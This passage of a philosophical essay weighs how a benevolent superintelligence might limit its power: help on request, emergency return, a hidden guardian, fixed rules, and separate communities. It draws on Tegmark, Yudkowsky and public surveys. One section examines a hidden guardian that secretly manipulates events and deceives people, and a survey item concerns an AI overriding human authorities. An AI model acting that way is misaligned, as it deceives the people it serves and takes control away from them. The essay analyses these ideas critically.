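A mind that stays only to adjust one girl's implant has given up almost all its power over everyday life, and she still gets her treatment. Several writers have proposed similar arrangements for everyone, in which the mind stays but does much less than in the fifty-year example. Some of these appear in *Life 3.0* (2017), where the physicist Max Tegmark imagines twelve futures with and without superintelligence. None of the twelve has a superintelligence that helps people for a while and then leaves, but two come close.

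### Help on request

The simplest arrangement is that the mind does nothing until somebody asks. Nick Bostrom described two machines of this kind in *Superintelligence* (2014). An oracle only answers questions, while a genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. Neither imposes anything on the person who asks, so the usual complaints about paternalism don't apply.

Conflicting requests are a problem. Suppose one government asks for a missile shield and its neighbour asks for missiles that can get through it. If the mind helps both, it supplies an arms race, and if it helps only one, it may decide a war. To avoid this, it could accept only requests that concern the asker's own life, such as medical treatment. Most patients would be as safe as before, but nobody would be preventing wars.

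Some people can't ask for help. A two-year-old with malaria needs an adult to ask for her, and the adult may not realise how ill she is. In Singer's pond example, the passer-by rescues the child without waiting for her to call out. The mind could let people sign up in advance for help if they or their children were in danger. But people could also sign up to have it manage their money, diets and marital disputes, and if enough of them did, full care would return by consent.

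Others will ask the mind for help only because their rivals do. A lawyer who wants to write her own arguments will lose cases to lawyers who let the mind write theirs. Like the fish farmers, the lawyers would need an enforced rule, such as the ban on computers in chess tournaments. The mind could also make everybody wait a week for an answer. That would give a mathematics student time to find the answer herself, but a child with meningitis would die.

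### Coming back for an emergency

On The Diary Of A CEO, Russell gave an asteroid as his example of an emergency. It is an easy case, because everyone would agree that it was an emergency and it would hardly ever happen. But if an asteroid were about to kill as many people as the number of children who die before the age of five each year, nobody would doubt that the mind should come back. A mind that returns for the asteroid and not for the children needs a reason other than the number of deaths. It might say that people can learn to save the children without its help, but may never be able to stop a large asteroid. That is a fair reason, but children would still die while people were learning.

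Somebody also has to decide which emergencies would bring the mind back. If the mind decides alone, people are back under a power they don't control. If governments decide by vote, a government massacring its own citizens will vote no. A list agreed before the mind leaves would be better. It might include any asteroid above a certain size and any epidemic likely to kill more than ten million people. But a government losing a war could let a disease spread until it was bad enough to bring the mind back. The mind would probably notice, and would then have to judge for itself whether to come, which the list was supposed to prevent.

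Tegmark's "gatekeeper" is a superintelligence with only one task, which is to prevent anyone from creating another superintelligence. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), a summary of Tegmark's twelve futures, says it otherwise interferes as little as it can. People have plenty of robots slightly less intelligent than themselves, but they would still lose a great deal, because technological progress is held back forever.

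Expecting rescue may also make people careless, a problem economists call moral hazard. Eliezer Yudkowsky raises this danger in *Free to Optimize* (2009), an essay about how a much stronger mind could help people without spoiling their lives. If people believe that help is completely reliable, they feel less pressure to use their own strength.

Suppose a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people has a 2% chance of happening each year, or 1% if people take precautions. If people take precautions but have no greater mind to rescue them, an average of one million die each year. If they rely on the mind and drop every precaution, the chance returns to 2%, but a mind that saves 90% of the victims lowers the average to 200,000 deaths a year. Relying on the mind leads to more deaths than taking precautions without it only if the mind saves fewer than half of the victims.

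The calculation leaves out disasters too small to bring the mind back. A town that neglects its flood wall because it trusts the mind to stop the worst floods will have no protection from a smaller one that kills five hundred people. Carelessness could therefore do most of its harm in medium-sized disasters.

Yudkowsky considers whether a superintelligence could pretend that it wouldn't help and then help anyway. He remarks that this didn't work too well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, successive chairs of the US Federal Reserve. A superintelligence might lie more convincingly, but he thinks people want to steer their own lives, not just believe they do. An honest superintelligence could limit its help, much as insurers make customers pay the first part of any claim. For example, it could save everyone in a burning city but leave them to rebuild it.

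### A guardian nobody can see

As Conn describes it, Tegmark's "protector god" knows and can do practically everything, but hides so well that many people doubt it exists. It makes people as happy as possible by intervening only in ways that preserve their feeling of control. For example, it might let a useful mould drift into a biologist's dish or make a terrorist's detonator fail.

One advantage of greater minds staying hidden is that people cannot count on being rescued, so they do not become careless. Medical schools also stay open, and no one feels useless beside a superior being. The theologian John Hick defended God's hiddenness on similar grounds in *Evil and the God of Love* (1966), arguing that people need some distance from God to develop freely.

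A guardian that helps people in secret has to let some of them die to avoid being discovered. It can pass off one cure as luck, but if malaria, cancer and heart disease all disappeared in the same month, people would look for an explanation. It might spread the cures over fifty years so that each looked like ordinary progress, but patients would die in the meantime so that everyone else could feel in control.

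The feeling would also be partly false. The biologist deserves some credit for seeing what the mould could do, but less than she thinks. If the secret came out, every living scientist would have to wonder which of their discoveries were really their own. Yudkowsky compares the wish to steer one's own life to the wish for a love affair with a real person rather than a puppet mistaken for one. Someone who wants that and is deceived still doesn't have it, even if they never find out.

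People don't seem to like the idea of unseen powers either. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), an experiment with 3,594 people about the use of AI in tax, welfare and bail decisions, included the statement that "anonymous forces beyond my control" make the decisions that affect one's life, which would be true under a hidden guardian. The average answer was 5.07 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

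Consent could remove some of the dishonesty of secret help. Patients in a drug trial agree not to know whether they are taking the drug, and people could similarly agree to let the mind help them without telling them when. But they would then know it was there, and some would become careless again. If they asked it to erase their memory of the agreement, their grandchildren would live under a deception they had never agreed to.

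### Better rules instead of a helper

Yudkowsky proposes that the mind should improve the rules of the world and then stop meddling. He got the idea from *stare decisis*, the principle that courts follow earlier decisions. He had thought this was blind respect for the past until he learned that its purpose is to make the law predictable, so that people can sign contracts and make plans.

He uses an example about money to show what is wrong with a helper who steps in case by case. An AI predicts that you will earn $999,750 this year if it leaves you alone. It wants you to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives you $250. You seem to have earned nearly all of your million. But if you had done nothing all year, the AI would have given you the whole million, so your work made no difference to how much you ended up with. Compare two other AIs that give everyone a fixed sum whatever they do:

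| What the AI does | You have, if you work | You have, if you don't | Difference your work makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tops you up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Gives you $250 | $1,000,000 | $250 | $999,750 |
| Gives you $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 |

The AI in the last row is far more generous than the one in the first, but it leaves you more in charge of your own life, because every dollar you earn adds a dollar to what you have. So help weakens people's control when it adjusts to cancel out whatever they do, and a large gift needn't do that.

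Yudkowsky objects to a greater mind that guarantees how your life will turn out, but he doesn't object to all help from one. If he were trying to cure cancer, he wouldn't care whether he or the AI succeeded. His objection therefore gives the mind no reason to withhold medicine.

He notes that people pray to gods but not to gravity, because gravity doesn't adapt to anybody's needs. Instead, they learn how gravity works and build aeroplanes. He would like a greater mind to give people a world whose rules are kinder than today's but just as stable, and simple enough to understand and use. In the fifty-year example, the mind disables weapons one at a time, for reasons no general can predict. It could instead ensure that no explosive above a certain power ever goes off, whoever made it. Countries could then plan their defences around that limit, as they do around mountains.

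A lawgiver who wants his laws to last has to stop changing them. According to Plutarch, Lycurgus of Sparta made the citizens swear to keep his laws until he came back from Delphi, and then starved himself to death so that he could never return.

One reader of the essay doubted that the rules could be simple, since a rule that keeps people safe in every situation might need something intelligent to apply it, and people would then still be living under an alien mind. Another reader answered that only the rules have to be understandable, not the mind that wrote them. That answer works for explosives but is less convincing for disease, because a rule against deadly viruses would have to cover viruses that don't exist yet.

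Another reader thought he would lose all motivation if he knew that someone had made life easier for him. This reaction is probably uncommon. People born after the discovery of antibiotics have easier lives than their great-grandparents had, and they haven't lost their motivation.

Fixed rules also allow no exceptions, which is a more serious problem. The ban on large explosions would stop people from blowing up a dangerous asteroid. If no rule covers a child who has fallen into a pond, a mind that has promised not to interfere must let her drown. One reader preferred fixed rules for government benefits to an official who decides what each person deserves. Many people would agree, but most people would also want the official to pull the child out of the pond.

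### Living apart

People could choose whether to live with the greater mind or somewhere without it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued for a framework in which people form whatever communities they like, provided that anyone may leave. Tegmark describes two versions of this arrangement. In one, a benevolent AI dictator divides the Earth into sectors with different ways of life but enforces a few rules everywhere. In the other, which he calls a "libertarian utopia", people and superintelligences live side by side and respect one another's property.

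A great advantage of separation is that 60% of people don't have to overrule the other 40%. It would have suited Tokelau badly, because a country of three atolls is hard to divide, but a planet has more room for groups to live apart.

Children make these arrangements difficult because they don't choose where they are born. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice Douglas dissented in part because he thought the court should have asked the children, who might want to be pianists or astronauts. A child with leukaemia in the independent community would have a stronger complaint than one who wanted to play the piano, especially if her cousin across the border could be cured in an afternoon. The mind could open a clinic at the border for any child who needed it. Most parents would use it, and their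 community would then have help on request.

People who grow up in the mind's care may never learn enough to manage outside it, which would make their right to leave hard to use. People in the independent community can leave easily, and many will when they are old or ill, so its doctors will get little practice treating the diseases of old age. The community may end up as a place for healthy people between twenty and sixty.

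A community living apart from the mind would also need protection. Neighbours who accepted the mind's help could soon become much richer and better armed, and only the mind could restrain them. The Amish similarly rely on the United States to defend them, but they can vote in its elections, while the community might have no such influence over the mind.

### The arrangements compared

The scores in the table depend on two assumptions. In the last row, the mind leaves behind vaccines and trained doctors, and in every row it is open about its power whenever the arrangement allows. A question mark means the score is disputable.

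| Arrangement | Interference by the mind | Domination by the mind | Room for achievement | Preventable deaths | Honesty towards people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full care | High | High | Low? | Very few | High |
| Hidden guardian | Medium | High | High? | Some | Very low |
| Help on request | Low | High? | Medium | Few | High |
| Better rules | Medium? | Low? | High | Some | High |
| Separate communities | High for some | High? | High for some | Many, all on one side | High |
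| Emergency return | Low | High? | High | Many? | High |
| Final departure | None | None | High? | Most | High |

Most of the disputes about domination come from power that the mind keeps but seldom uses, which matters much more to Pettit than to Carter and Kramer. Help on request would deserve a low domination score even by Pettit's standard if the mind could not act until someone asked, because people would then control when it acts. Better rules deserve their low score only if the mind can no longer change them. People who live apart from the mind are still within its reach, so they are as subject to its power as anyone else unless it binds itself to stay away from them.

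Whether better rules interfere with people depends on the rule. One that prevents large explosives limits what a general can do, but one that prevents malaria takes away nobody's options.

Yudkowsky would dispute the high achievement score given to the hidden guardian, because the guardian may have arranged the success. Suits's game-players would dispute the low one given to full care, since they could climb mountains and build houses all day. The score for final departure is too high for people who are very ill.

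A greater mind that left but agreed to return in emergencies could prevent nearly as many deaths as one that provided full care, if the agreed list of emergencies were long. But it would then rarely be away.

### What people would choose

In *Superintelligence survey*, Tegmark (2017) charted the answers of the first 14,866 people who responded to an open invitation on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on the risks of AI. Respondents said whether they wanted superintelligence at all, who should be in control if it arrived, and which of the twelve futures they preferred. Tegmark planned to keep updating the charts.

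Those charts are poor evidence of what the public wants. The respondents chose themselves, and anyone who answers a questionnaire that goes with a book about superintelligence is unusually interested in the subject. More respondents of the same kind wouldn't correct that bias, so the sample's size doesn't give it the margin of error of less than one percentage point that a random sample would have. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), which used a more conventional sample, reports that three-quarters of 2,000 American adults wanted strong regulation of AI development, but its questions were about how companies should build AI, not how much power to give it.

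Two newer surveys did include questions about power, with very different results. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* describes a poll of 1,496 likely American voters aged 18 to 39, sponsored by the free-market Heartland Institute. Rasmussen Reports asked whether, if AI continued to improve, they would take power from most human lawmakers and give an advanced AI authority over most public policy (question quoted in The Washington Times, 2025). Of the respondents, 41% were in favour and 49% against. The poll also found that 35% would let an AI control all the world's largest militaries to reduce casualties, roughly as the mind in the fifty-year example does, while 56% would not.

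The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that gathers public opinion on AI, asked 1,103 people in 69 countries how they would most like their community to make decisions. Almost half (49.7%) chose an AI that helped them understand the issues while they made the decision. Another 8.4% chose a human who decided for them, and 3.7% chose an AI that decided for them.

The surveys differ in the choices they offered as well as in their samples. The American voters could pick lawmakers or an AI, and Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute thinks many of them believe the present system is failing them. In the international survey, people could also choose to decide for themselves with an AI's help, and many of those who would prefer an AI to lawmakers might like this third option best. If so, help on request would be the most popular of these arrangements, at least for decisions that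 directly affect people's own lives.

Neither survey described the AI as benevolent. The Collective Intelligence Project came closer by asking people to assume that an AI would decide more accurately than humans. Even then, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, which counts against Yudkowsky's proposal. The project's *Democracy and AI* (2025) summarises one of its earlier surveys, in which 28% thought an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculated that the outcome would be better.

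Opinions may also change with experience. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compared surveys from before and after chatbots became popular, and found that far fewer people in the later surveys wanted an AI to make decisions with humans stepping in only when necessary. Support for this arrangement rose only for hiring, from about 18% to 20%. Fifty years of excellent care might make people more willing to let an AI decide.

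The people who would lose the most from a departure were also the least likely to answer the survey. The Collective Intelligence Project recruited its participants online and acknowledges that they needed reliable internet access, that most lived in cities and that 67% were under 35. A mother in a village outside N'Djamena might rank the arrangements quite differently.
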